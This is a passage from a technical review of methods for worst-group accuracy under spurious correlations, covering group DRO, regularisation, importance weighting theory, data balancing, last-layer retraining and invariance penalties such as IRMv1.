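| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
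| Strong L2 | Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong L2 | CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

The results on CelebA and MultiNLI match the argument's prediction. With standard regularisation, both methods fit the training data almost perfectly, and group DRO gains less than one point at test. On CelebA, group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 59 points lower at test than in training. The strong L2 penalty reduces that gap to seven points.

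Regularisation does not help ERM in the same way. Once the network can no longer fit everything, ERM makes its errors in the small groups, where they add little to the average loss. On Waterbirds, the strong penalty lowers ERM's worst-group test accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. The large gains therefore come from combining regularisation with the worst-group objective.

Regularised group DRO lost little average accuracy compared with ERM. With early stopping, its average test accuracy was between 0.6 and 2.8 points lower than ERM's. With the strong L2 penalty, it was 2.3 points lower on CelebA and 0.9 points higher on Waterbirds. The type of regularisation also mattered, since only early stopping worked on BERT. Sagawa and colleagues tried seven L2 penalties on that model, from 0.01 to 10, and none did better than no penalty.

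The Waterbirds result with standard regularisation does not fit the argument. Both networks classified every training image correctly, but group DRO's test accuracy on the worst group was 17 points higher. Sagawa and colleagues still describe the two methods as performing similarly. If the worst group was waterbirds on land in both cases, it had 642 test images and the difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the size of the test set cannot explain the gap. Variation between training runs might explain part of it.

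A second case of this kind does include repeated runs. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 on 2% of CelebA, with 33 images in the smallest group. They used no early stopping or strong regularisation and trained until the network fitted every image. Over ten runs, mean worst-group accuracy was 43.1% for ERM and 60.4% for group DRO, with standard errors below three points.

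Group DRO can thus help even when the network reaches perfect training accuracy. A plausible explanation is that the group weights influence which features the network learns before it has fitted all the training data. Even so, group DRO did eight to nine points better on Waterbirds with stronger regularisation.

### Adjusting for group size

Regularisation does not shrink the generalisation gap equally for all groups. In the strongly penalised group DRO model for Waterbirds, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test on the smallest group and by 1.0 point on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added an estimate of the gap to each group's training loss:

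$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \Big(\hat R_g(\theta) + \frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group, and $C$ is a constant that the user has to choose. The square root comes from standard generalisation bounds, which shrink at this rate as the sample grows. With $C=2$, the value that worked best on the Waterbirds validation set, the adjustments are:

| Group | Training images | $2/\sqrt{n_g}$ |
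|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.034 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.062 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0.147 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0.267 |

The added term is constant for each group, so it changes which group counts as the worst without changing the gradient of any group's loss. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, ties with the largest, landbirds on land, when its training loss is 0.233 lower. For example, if the largest group has a loss of 0.300, which corresponds to a probability of about 74% for the correct label, the smallest group would need a loss of 0.067, or a probability of about 94%.

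This is the baseline formula from the previous section with $r_g=-C/\sqrt{n_g}$, but here it gives more weight to small groups, where a low training loss is weak evidence of a low test loss. It also depends on regularisation, because once every training loss is close to zero, the model can barely lower the small group's loss any further.

On Waterbirds, the adjustment raised worst-group test accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. With $C=4$ it overcompensated, and performance improved on the small groups but worsened on landbirds on land. On CelebA, where even the smallest group has over a thousand images, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%.

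### Why weights lose their effect

Shared minimisers explain why group DRO need not help, but not why training so often reaches nearly the same model with or without weights. Research on importance weighting, which multiplies each example's loss by a fixed number, offers an explanation.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with 5,000 training images of each. They weighted the two classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256 and measured how many test images the network called dogs. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 epochs most of the weighted networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

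They saw the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases, but the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so training may stop while the weights still matter. An L2 penalty also preserved some of the weights' effect, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not.

The shape of the usual classification loss accounts for this. Let $z$ be the model's score for the correct label, positive when the prediction is right. For large $z$, the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-z})$ is close to $e^{-z}$, and multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

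$$w\,e^{-z} = e^{-(z-\log w)}$$

A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as lowering the score by $\log 100 = 4.6$. This shift matters when scores are around 5. But a model that classifies everything correctly can always lower its loss by scaling up its parameters, so the scores keep growing and a shift of 4.6 becomes negligible.

When a linear classifier can separate the two classes, gradient descent approaches the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. Wang and colleagues explain that weights do not change this boundary because giving a point a weight of 3 is like including it three times, and copies of a point do not move the boundary. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives the formal proof and also covers some non-linear networks under similar conditions.

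An L2 penalty stops the parameters from growing without limit, so the shift of $\log w$ keeps some of its effect. Dropout does not penalise large parameters, which is consistent with the different results Byrd and Lipton saw for the two methods. They were uneasy about relying on an L2 penalty, because its strength then determines how much the importance weights count, and no principle links that strength to the weights' influence.

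These results concern fixed weights, but group DRO changes its weights during training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to any method that repeatedly minimises a weighted average of the training losses, including group DRO.

The simplest case is a linear model with squared loss, more parameters than examples, and linearly independent inputs (no input is a weighted sum of the others). Every gradient step adds a multiple of each training input to the parameters. The weights on the examples change these multiples, but the total change is always a combination of the same inputs, and exactly one such combination fits all the labels.

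For example, take two inputs $x_1=(1,0,1)$ and $x_2=(0,1,1)$ with labels $1$ and $-1$. Starting from zero, training can only reach parameters of the form $a x_1 + b x_2$. Fitting the labels requires $2a+b=1$ and $a+2b=-1$, so $a=1$, $b=-1$ and the parameters are $(1,-1,0)$. Weighting the second example a thousand times more heavily changes the path training takes, but it still ends at the same parameters.

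Zhai and colleagues tested this on six images of handwritten digits, five 0s and one 1. ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same linear model. A small L2 penalty made no visible difference. With a penalty 100 times larger, the training loss stayed above zero and the three methods produced different models.

They proved results for several combinations of model and loss:

| Model | Loss | L2 penalty | How the reweighted model compares with ERM |
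|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Squared | No | Identical |
| Very wide network | Squared | No | Predictions converge as width grows |
| Very wide network | Squared | Yes | Predictions differ by order $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ at most if training risk falls below $\epsilon$ |
| Linear | Logistic | No | Same decision boundary (maximum margin) |
| Very wide network | Logistic | Yes | If training risk is low, same label as a maximum-margin classifier wherever that classifier is confident |

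All of these theorems assume small learning rates and training that continues indefinitely. Most also require each example's weight to settle at a value above zero. The networks must be fully connected and wide enough that a linear approximation around their initial parameters describes them throughout training. For such a network with logistic loss and no penalty, the parameters grow without limit and the approximation breaks down, so there is no corresponding theorem.

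Sagawa and colleagues used pretrained networks of ordinary width and trained them for a finite number of epochs, so the 17-point gain on Waterbirds does not contradict these theorems.

The regularisation had to be strong because a penalty too weak to raise the training loss leaves the model close to ERM. Training accuracy can stay high even when the loss rises. With the strong penalty, the group DRO model for Waterbirds still classified 99.1% of its training images correctly.

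### Does a larger model make things worse?

In their 2020 paper on overparameterisation, Sagawa and colleagues varied model size. They trained networks of increasing width on CelebA, weighting each group by the inverse of its size. The narrowest network had a worst-group test error of 25.6%, while the networks large enough to fit every training image had errors above 60%. On Waterbirds they used logistic regression on random combinations of image features. The worst-group error was 26.6% with 90 features and at best 42.4% once the model fitted every training example. Average error fell as the models grew.

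They also proved that this can happen in a simplified linear model. Its inputs consist of one core feature, one spurious feature and many noise features, which the model can use to memorise individual examples. Training favours the solution with the smallest parameters, and each memorised example makes them larger, so the model learns the rule that requires memorising fewer examples. If the minority is small enough, that rule uses the spurious feature.

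Under the theorem's conditions, the worst-group error of a sufficiently large model is at least two thirds, even with reweighting. A model without noise features can have an error below one quarter. But these conditions are extreme. At most one in 2,001 training examples can be from the minority, and there must be at least 100 minority examples, so the training set needs more than 200,000 examples. The spurious feature must also be almost free of noise. In Waterbirds the minority share is 5%, so the theorem shows that the mechanism is possible but can't be used to predict the result there.

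Simulations with less extreme data support the same mechanism. With 3,000 examples, 90% of them in the majority groups, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, and the largest models had about 55%. When the groups were the same size, or when the spurious feature contained only noise, the larger models did better than the small ones.

Later papers found that increasing model size is often harmless, but they mostly studied ERM. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) reports that larger models trained with ERM rarely did worse on the worst group, and that larger pretrained models did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) proves that increasing model size helps or does no harm for ERM in a random-feature regression model with two groups. It reports a different pattern in the classification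 version and leaves that case open.

These findings are compatible with the 2020 paper, which reports that ERM did badly on the worst group at every model size. Reweighting helps small models because they cannot fit all the training data, but larger models lose this benefit and end up closer to ERM.

### Alternatives to a stronger penalty

Wang and colleagues argue that the exponential tail of the usual loss causes the problem. They replace that loss with one that falls like $1/z^\alpha$ for large scores $z$. With $\alpha=1$, a weight of 100 has the same effect as dividing the score by 100, and this effect does not fade as the scores grow. For linear classifiers, they prove that the final boundary depends on the weights with this loss.

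They also proved that, in one setting with imbalanced classes, the new loss can reach a low test error, while the maximum-margin classifier's error is at least one eighth if the imbalance is severe. The weights needed for this grow with the cube of the imbalance, so if one class is ten times as common as the other, the rare class needs a weight of about 1,000 instead of the usual 10.

The new loss helped on the small CelebA sample but did not remove the need for regularisation. On a test set with equal groups, networks that fitted every training image reached 78.7% average accuracy with the usual loss and 82.7% with the new one, using the same squared weights. Early stopping with the usual loss gave 85.1%. The new loss also raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 60.4% to 66.5% without early stopping.

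*Importance Tempering* (2022) proposes another substitute for weighting that improves worst-group accuracy in overparameterised models. The paper presents this result as evidence against the idea that overparameterisation itself makes networks rely on spurious features. *Sharp analysis of out-of-distribution error for "importance-weighted" estimators in the overparameterized regime* (2024) studies models that fit every example but still respond to the examples' importance weights. In this analysis, weights that depend on group size lowered the worst-group error but raised the majority's error.

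More recent work regularises the network's internal representation. In *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) average the representations of each group. Differences between these averages across backgrounds within a class give a spurious direction, and differences across classes on the same background give a core direction. They add a term to the worst-group loss that penalises a classifier for relying on the spurious direction and rewards it for relying on the core direction. The method requires the same group labels as group DRO.

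They report a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 78.6% for group DRO and 69.1% for ERM. On CelebA the figures are 91.4%, 89.0% and 62.6%. The group DRO and ERM figures come from the earlier benchmark by Yang and colleagues. Sagawa and colleagues reached 90.5% on Waterbirds using group DRO with a strong penalty and group adjustment, so much of the apparent advantage on that dataset may come from how each team tuned group DRO.

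Worst-group accuracy can depend heavily on tuning. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained more than 5,000 models with ERM, group DRO and other methods. They found that a poor choice of settings, even within carefully chosen ranges, could lower worst-group test accuracy by more than 70%. They chose settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set, which requires group labels for that set too.

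## Whether simpler balancing does as well

Group DRO uses group labels, unlike ERM, so its advantage over ERM might come from the labels and not from the worst-group objective. A fair test would compare it with a simpler method that uses the same labels. Sagawa and colleagues ran one such test with a method they call upweighting, which draws examples from each group with equal probability and minimises the average loss. They tried the same range of L2 penalties for ERM, upweighting and group DRO, and for each method they kept the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

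The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent, with the standard error in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 (1.9) | 88.0 (1.3) | 91.4 (1.1) |
| CelebA | 47.8 (3.7) | 83.3 (2.8) | 88.9 (2.3) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 (1.6) | 64.8 (1.6) | 77.7 (1.4) |

On the two image datasets, upweighting achieves almost 90% of group DRO's gain over ERM. The remaining gap is only about two standard errors on Waterbirds and one and a half on CelebA.

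Group DRO also had an extra setting to tune, the adjustment for group size, although Sagawa and colleagues tried the adjustment at only one penalty strength per dataset to limit this advantage. On Waterbirds, group DRO without the adjustment reached at most 86.0% in their other experiments, below upweighting's 88.0%. The comparison is rough because those runs used fixed settings, but the adjustment may account for group DRO's whole lead on that dataset.

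MultiNLI is different. Group DRO is 13 points ahead there, and upweighting does slightly worse than ERM.

### Why equal weights fail on MultiNLI

In MultiNLI, 7% of the training examples contain one of the negation words. These examples make up three of the six groups, so weighting the groups equally raises their share of the training signal from 7% to 50%. An entailed sentence with a negation word then counts 44 times as much as one without. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the network fitted the rare group extremely closely at the expense of the others.

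*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) offers a related explanation. When a negation word is present, the label is "contradiction" 76% of the time, but this helps a classifier on only a small part of the data, so it has to learn other features anyway. Balancing removes the correlation completely, and the paper conjectures that the loss of usable data outweighs the benefit of removing such a mild shortcut. Group DRO bases its weights on the losses, so it can correct the shortcut without giving every rare group a sixth of the total weight.

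The result counts against equal weights, but some other set of fixed weights might still match group DRO on this dataset.

### Subsampling and a wider search

Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods on the same three datasets and on CivilComments, the toxic-comment task from *WILDS*. The spurious attribute in CivilComments is whether a comment mentions an identity, such as a gender, race or religion. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

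Two of the simple methods, group reweighting and group subsampling, use group labels. Group reweighting is the same as upweighting. Group subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one. Class reweighting balances only the classes, so it needs no attribute labels for training.

| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
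| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Class reweighting | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the highest mean, but only because of MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group subsampling averages 82.2%, while group reweighting and group DRO both average 81.3%. The differences between the methods that use group labels were statistically significant only on MultiNLI.

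Subsampling does about as well as group DRO with very little data. It keeps 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of the 162,770 in CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues take this as a sign that either these benchmarks are too easy or the other methods make poor use of the remaining data. Subsampling was also about seven times faster per epoch than group DRO and depended less on regularisation. When only weak regularisation was allowed, mean accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling, 10.3 for group DRO and 12.0 for group reweighting. Removing examples can move a classifier's decision boundary even when the network fits all the remaining ones, whereas reweighting often fails to move the boundary of a network that fits all its training examples.

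Perhaps more surprisingly, ERM reaches 85.5% on Waterbirds here, compared with 63.7% in the experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, so group DRO's lead shrinks from 27.7 points to 1.6. Both teams chose settings by worst-group validation accuracy, but Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely. They varied the batch size from 2 to 128 and the learning rate independently of the penalty, while Sagawa and colleagues used batches of 128 and one learning rate for each penalty. The best ERM setting on Waterbirds had a batch size of 4. A large part of the lead in the original experiment therefore came from a narrow search of ERM's settings.

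### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of a classifier is a linear function that turns the network's internal features into a prediction. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) balances the data for this layer alone. The paper found that ERM learns more about birds than its worst-group accuracy suggests. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images, but 93.7% when the backgrounds were plain grey. A network trained only on birds against their usual backgrounds went from 38.4% to 94%. These networks had features for recognising the bird, but gave too much weight to the background when both were present.

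Their method, deep feature reweighting, has four steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM, without using group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Make a balanced set from the validation data by keeping the whole smallest group and an equal number of random examples from each of the others.
4. Fit a new last layer on this set by logistic regression, with an L1 penalty that sets many of the weights to zero.

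They repeat the last two steps ten times with different random subsets and average the resulting layers. The penalty strength is the only setting to tune.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | ERM with a new last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.9 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 69.9 | 70.1 |

Retraining one layer matches group DRO on three datasets. On MultiNLI, it recovers most of the gain that equal weights for the whole network failed to recover, but group DRO is still three points ahead. Kirichenko and colleagues took the group DRO figures from earlier papers, so the two methods were not tuned in the same way.

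The methods also use different data. Group DRO uses the validation set only to choose settings, while last-layer retraining trains on it but needs no group labels in the training set. Training on the validation set particularly helps on Waterbirds, where that set is balanced across backgrounds. Its 1,199 images include well over 100 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. The MultiNLI validation set doesn't have this advantage because it is a random sample less than half the size of the training set.

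Last-layer retraining can work only if ERM has already learned the core features. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. The task was to tell cars from trucks, and the digit was the spurious attribute. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer came close to the best achievable accuracy. When it agreed in all of them, the network had learned too little about the vehicles for a new last layer to do well.

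### Better features or a better last layer

If ERM already learns the core features, group DRO may improve little besides the last layer. To test this, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*) trained networks with ERM, reweighting and group DRO, then gave each a new last layer fitted to the same kind of balanced validation data. Any remaining difference must come from the features.

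On Waterbirds, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% before the step and group DRO 90.6%. With new last layers, ERM had 91.1% and group DRO 90.0%. Across six datasets, including MultiNLI and a set of chest X-rays, no robust training method beat ERM by more than one or two points after retraining. (The X-ray set had no group labels for training, so group DRO was not part of that comparison.)

Training a new last layer did not improve the best group DRO models, so their last layers must already have been close to optimal. It did improve group DRO models that had trained for too long and lost worst-group accuracy. Those models therefore still had the features they needed, and early stopping had mainly kept the last layer from getting worse.

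Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of pretrained network affects the features much more than the choice of training method. After last-layer retraining, a ResNet-50 that started from random parameters reached 56% on Waterbirds, compared with 94% for one pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ConvNext Large, a newer convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA after ordinary ERM training and last-layer retraining. Izmailov and colleagues compared these figures with published group DRO results on weaker networks, so the experiment does not show how group DRO would do with the same pretrained network.

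Waterbirds is a poor test of feature learning because ImageNet features already work well on it. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 reached 88.2% when only a new last layer was trained on Waterbirds, about the same as training the whole network with upweighting. Many of the bird types in Waterbirds are classes in the larger ImageNet, which may also explain why a few hundred images are enough for subsampling. On the other datasets, training the features on the task itself helped more.

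### Other kinds of subgroup shift

These experiments mostly concern spurious correlations. Yang and colleagues tested a wider range of shifts by running 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes. They tried 16 random settings for each algorithm on each dataset and repeated the best setting with three random seeds, training over 10,000 models in all.

The main results are for the case where attributes are unlabelled, so methods that normally use groups use classes instead. Group DRO then minimises the loss on the worst class. Its mean worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets was 64.5%, compared with 64.3% for sampling each class equally often and 59.9% for ERM. With classes as groups, the worst-case objective therefore did almost no better than balancing.

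Deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer, had the highest mean, 66.2%. Retraining the last layer with class-balanced sampling came next at 66.1%. On Waterbirds, however, the class-balanced method reached only 76.3%, against 89.0% for deep feature reweighting. A likely reason for this gap is that the Waterbirds validation set is balanced, so a last layer fitted to it can avoid the background shortcut without group labels.

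Yang and colleagues also balanced the data separately for the features and for the last layer. The table gives the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points, averaged over the datasets where each shift is dominant.

| Main shift | Balanced features | Balanced last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance (some attributes are rare) | +1.1 | 0.0 |
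| Attribute generalisation (some attributes are absent from training) | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The first two rows are consistent with the finding that ERM's weakness is in its last layer rather than its features. Under attribute imbalance, only balancing the features helped, and the gain was small. Nothing helped when attributes were absent from training. The full comparison of 20 algorithms showed the same pattern, with consistent gains on spurious correlations and class imbalance but little or no progress on the other two shifts.

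### When the rare groups are tiny

Delzer and Bender reproduced several correction methods on datasets with very few minority examples. Their nine settings were Follicles, a medical dataset they used as it was, and two versions of each of four image tasks, one with a single minority group and one with two. Every dataset except Follicles had 800 training images, with 8 in each minority group, and 200 validation images, with 2 in each minority group. The tasks included finding cancer in tissue slides, where the colour of the slide depends on the hospital.

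In one study, researchers trained a ResNet-18 from random parameters with ERM and then tried to repair it. Group DRO had higher worst-group accuracy than last-layer retraining in seven of the nine settings. Average worst-group accuracy across all nine was 48.4% for group DRO, 35.8% for last-layer retraining and 22.3% for the unrepaired networks.

This setting favours group DRO, but the comparison put last-layer retraining at a disadvantage. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender retrained the last layer on a balanced subset of the training images, although Kirichenko and colleagues recommend held-out data. That subset had 32 images in most settings, and the network usually classified all of them correctly already, so there was almost no loss to learn from. On Follicles, where there were 93 training images per group and the network still misclassified some of them, last-layer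 retraining beat group DRO by 70.8% to 66.7%. Group DRO was also at a disadvantage, because it started from an already biased network in which most training losses were small.

Both methods did worse on average than counterfactual knowledge distillation, which balances the data by creating new examples. A generative model edits an image until the classifier's prediction changes, and a teacher then judges whether the correct label has changed too. If it has not, the edited image joins the training set with its original label, which enlarges the groups where the shortcut fails. The method averaged 63.4% without group labels, but its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so the method had information that group DRO did not.

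### How much depends on a labelled validation set

Nearly all the methods above use a validation set with group labels, even those that train without them. Idrissi and colleagues measured how much these validation labels help by choosing settings by average validation accuracy instead. The table gives the mean worst-group test accuracy over their four datasets.

| Settings chosen by | ERM | Group reweighting | Group subsampling | Group DRO |
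|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-group validation accuracy | 73.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 80.5 |
| Average validation accuracy | 57.9 | 61.2 | 68.4 | 65.6 |

Choosing ERM's settings with group-labelled validation data raises its accuracy by 15.6 points, and switching from this tuned ERM to group DRO adds another 7.0. If the switch to group DRO comes first, it adds 7.7 points, and tuning with the group labels then adds 14.9. In either order, the labelled validation data contributes about twice as much as group DRO. Without that data, group DRO is less accurate than both subsampling and ERM tuned with group labels.

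Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has group-labelled validation data should train on it as well as use it for tuning. Tuning also requires enough labelled examples from each group. With two validation images in a minority group, as in most of Delzer and Bender's settings, measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a poor model can easily score higher than a better one by chance.

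Yang and colleagues found that stopping training when accuracy on the worst class is highest works as a substitute for stopping when worst-group accuracy is highest, and it needs no group labels. Across six datasets, worst-group accuracy was on average 1.8 points lower with this substitute, and 15.0 points lower when the stopping point was chosen by overall accuracy. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, the losses were 0.4 and 30.9 points, respectively.

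Worst-class accuracy is a good guide when the worst group makes up much of a class or belongs to a class that the model classifies poorly overall. It can fail when the spurious attribute predicts both classes equally well. In Delzer and Bender's datasets with two minority groups, this attribute matches the label in 98% of each class. A classifier that uses only the spurious attribute would have a worst-class accuracy of 98% on similarly skewed validation data, and would rank above one that uses the core feature and is 95% accurate in every group.

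## Invariance penalties: IRM, V-REx and feature matching

Invariance penalties require only environment labels, not labels for the spurious attribute. They differ in which property of the model must stay the same across training environments.

### Three kinds of invariance

Suppose a model consists of a function $\Phi$ that turns an input into features and a classifier $w$ that turns the features into a prediction, so $f = w\circ\Phi$. For any two environments $e$ and $e'$, a method can require one of the following:

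- The same distribution of features: $P_e(\Phi(X)) = P_{e'}(\Phi(X))$. CORAL penalises differences between the covariances of the features. Domain-adversarial training has a second network guess the environment from the features, and adjusts the features until it guesses badly.
- The same best classifier: a single $w$ has the lowest possible risk in every environment. For squared loss and cross-entropy, this means that $\mathbb{E}_e[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h] = \mathbb{E}_{e'}[Y\mid\Phi(X)=h]$ for every feature value $h$ that occurs in both environments. This is the IRM condition.
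- The same risk: $R_e(f) = R_{e'}(f)$. This is the V-REx condition.

Two earlier examples show how far these conditions differ. One is Colored MNIST with two equally common labels. The other is the regression problem in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, with a variance $\sigma^2$ of 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other.

| The model uses | Same feature distribution? | Same best classifier? | Same risk? |
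|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (Colored MNIST) | Yes, half the digits are red in both | No, colour matches the label 80% or 90% of the time | No, the error is 20% or 10% |
| Shape (Colored MNIST) | Yes | Yes, shape matches the label 75% of the time | Yes, the error is 25% |
| $X_1$ (regression) | No, its variance is 10 or 20 | Yes, the best coefficient is 1 | No, the squared error is 10 or 20 |

Only the IRM condition gives the desired answer in all three rows.

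### Where feature matching goes wrong

Colour and shape both satisfy the feature-matching condition in Colored MNIST. Predicting from colour gives the lower training error, so a method that matches features and minimises the average loss will rely on colour.

Matching can also remove useful features. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which half the examples are positive in one environment and 90% in the other. With matched features, a classifier must call the same share of examples positive in both. If it is perfect in the first environment, it therefore misclassifies at least 40% of the examples in the second. (The paper says its accuracy would be at most 20%, but matching the shares allows up to 60%.)

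A stricter variant matches the distribution of features within each class, $P_e(\Phi(X)\mid Y)$. This excludes colour as a feature, since 80% of the digits with label 1 are red in one environment and 90% in the other. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that this variant could solve Colored MNIST as well as IRM does. But it fails if, for example, one environment has more sevens among its high digits. They proved that if only the distribution of a discrete input changes, then for almost any change no informative representation meets the matching requirement, even though the unmodified input would work perfectly well.

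The usual justification for matching is a bound from the theory of domain adaptation, where one adapts a model from a labelled environment to a known unlabelled one. The error in the new environment is at most the sum of three terms: the error in the old environment, the distance between the two feature distributions, and the error of the best single classifier for both environments. The third term depends on the features, and matching can increase it, though people often treat it as a constant.

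Of the three conditions, only feature matching can be checked without labels. *Unsupervised Representation Learning an Invariant Risk Minimization Perspective* (Norman and Meir, 2025) uses it to define an unsupervised version of IRM. One of the paper's methods finds directions in which the data vary a lot but equally in every environment. Such methods share feature matching's problem with Colored MNIST, because colour on its own has the same distribution in both training environments.

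### From IRM to IRMv1

IRM looks for the features and classifier with the lowest total risk, subject to the classifier being optimal in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

This is a two-level problem because checking the constraint for one $\Phi$ requires a separate minimisation in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into an ordinary loss in three steps.

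1. They replaced the constraint with a penalty. The obvious choice is the distance between $w$ and each environment's best classifier, but it behaves badly. In the regression example, let $\Phi$ multiply $X_2$ by a number $c$. The right answer is $c=0$. For any other $c$, the best coefficient on the scaled feature is $0.91/c$ or $0.95/c$, which grows without limit as $c$ approaches zero. The penalty is therefore largest right next to the solution.
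2. They measured the slope instead. If $w$ is the best classifier for a convex loss, the gradient of the risk with respect to $w$ is zero. The squared length of this gradient changes smoothly with $c$ and is zero at $c=0$.
3. They fixed the classifier. Otherwise a model could shrink its features and enlarge $w$ to compensate, which drives the gradient to zero without changing any prediction. The features can absorb any rescaling, so $w$ can simply be the number 1.

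The result is IRMv1, in which $\Phi$ now outputs the prediction itself:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \Big( R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}\, R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2 \Big)$$

The penalty measures whether scaling the model's outputs slightly up or down would reduce an environment's loss. Suppose the labels in Colored MNIST are $1$ and $-1$, the loss is half the squared error, and the model outputs $c$ or $-c$ depending on a single feature. If $\rho_e$ is the correlation between that feature and the label in environment $e$, the gradient of the loss with respect to this scaling is $c^2 - c\rho_e$.

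For colour, $\rho_e$ is 0.8 in one environment and 0.6 in the other. With $c=0.7$, the gradients are $-0.07$ and $0.07$, because larger outputs would reduce the loss in the first environment and smaller outputs would reduce it in the second. For shape, $\rho_e$ is 0.5 in both, so $c=0.5$ makes both gradients zero. The squared gradients for colour add up to only 0.0098, and the total loss is 0.51 for colour and 0.75 for shape. The shape model therefore has the lower objective only if $\lambda$ is above about 24.5.

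When training on small batches, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply the gradients from two separate batches, because squaring a single noisy gradient would overestimate the penalty. Their IRMv1 network reached 66.9% test accuracy on Colored MNIST, compared with 17.1% for ERM. However, they chose its settings using the test environment, which would not be available in a real project.

### The guarantee for linear models

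Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, in a linear setting, a classifier that is optimal in enough training environments is optimal in all of them. The data follow this model:

$$Y = \gamma\cdot Z_1 + \epsilon, \qquad X = S(Z_1, Z_2)$$

The noise $\epsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of the core variables $Z_1$. The variables $Z_2$ may be correlated with $Z_1$ and with the noise in any way, and these correlations may change between environments. The model's only input is $X$, a linear mixture of $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ from which a linear map can recover $Z_1$.

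Let $d$ be the dimension of $X$ and $r$ the rank of the learned representation, meaning the number of independent directions that it keeps. The training environments must lie in "linear general position". There must be more than $d - r + d/r$ of them, and for every non-zero vector $x$, the vectors

$$\mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top]\,x - \mathbb{E}_e[X\epsilon]$$

from the different environments must span more than $d-r$ dimensions. With ten input dimensions and a representation of rank 5, this requires at least eight environments. With rank 1, it requires at least 20.

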